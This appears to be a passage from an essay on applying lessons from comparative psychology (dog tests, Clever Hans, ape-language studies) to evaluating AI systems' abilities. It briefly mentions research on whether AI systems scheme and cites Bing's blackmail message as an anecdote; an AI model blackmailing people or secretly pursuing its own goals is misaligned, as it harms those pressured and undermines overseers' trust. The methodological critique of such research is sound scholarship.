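Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, advise AI researchers to learn from psychologists' mistakes in both overestimating and underestimating animals. In one early experiment, researchers put a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the reward, and researchers concluded that they could not keep track of hidden objects. Later work showed that the container had distracted them, and dogs did better on other tests. Language models' failures at sums such as 100100100 + 999999 may be similarly misleading. The models may fail because they receive text in chunks, and they do much better when researchers reduce this problem.

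The opposite mistake is to credit a system with too much ability, as people did with the horse Clever Hans. Some image-recognition programs identified objects as accurately as people, but made absurd mistakes when researchers altered the pictures in ways no human could see. The programs relied mostly on superficial features such as texture. Voudouris and colleagues therefore want researchers to check whether each experiment rules out other explanations of success and whether it suits the system being tested.

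In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues drew a similar lesson from attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They thought this research relied too much on anecdotes, was too quick to see human traits in apes, and lacked a clear theory. They warned that research on whether AI systems scheme, or secretly pursue their own goals, risked the same faults. By this standard, Bing's blackmail message is an anecdote. It would be useful evidence only if researchers had said in advance what a scheming model would do and had compared Bing's behaviour with that of a suitable control.

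Models have an advantage over apes as subjects because researchers can run the same model thousands of times from the same starting point and change one thing inside it. This would allow a version of the test that Sober proposed for chimpanzees, in which a single inner state should affect two different choices. Researchers could look for a pattern of activity that seems to represent what an opponent knows, alter it, and check whether this changes both what the model says the opponent will do and how the model itself plays. Both should change if the model has one representation of the opponent's knowledge. If it has learned to talk about opponents and to play against them as separate skills, altering the pattern might change only one.
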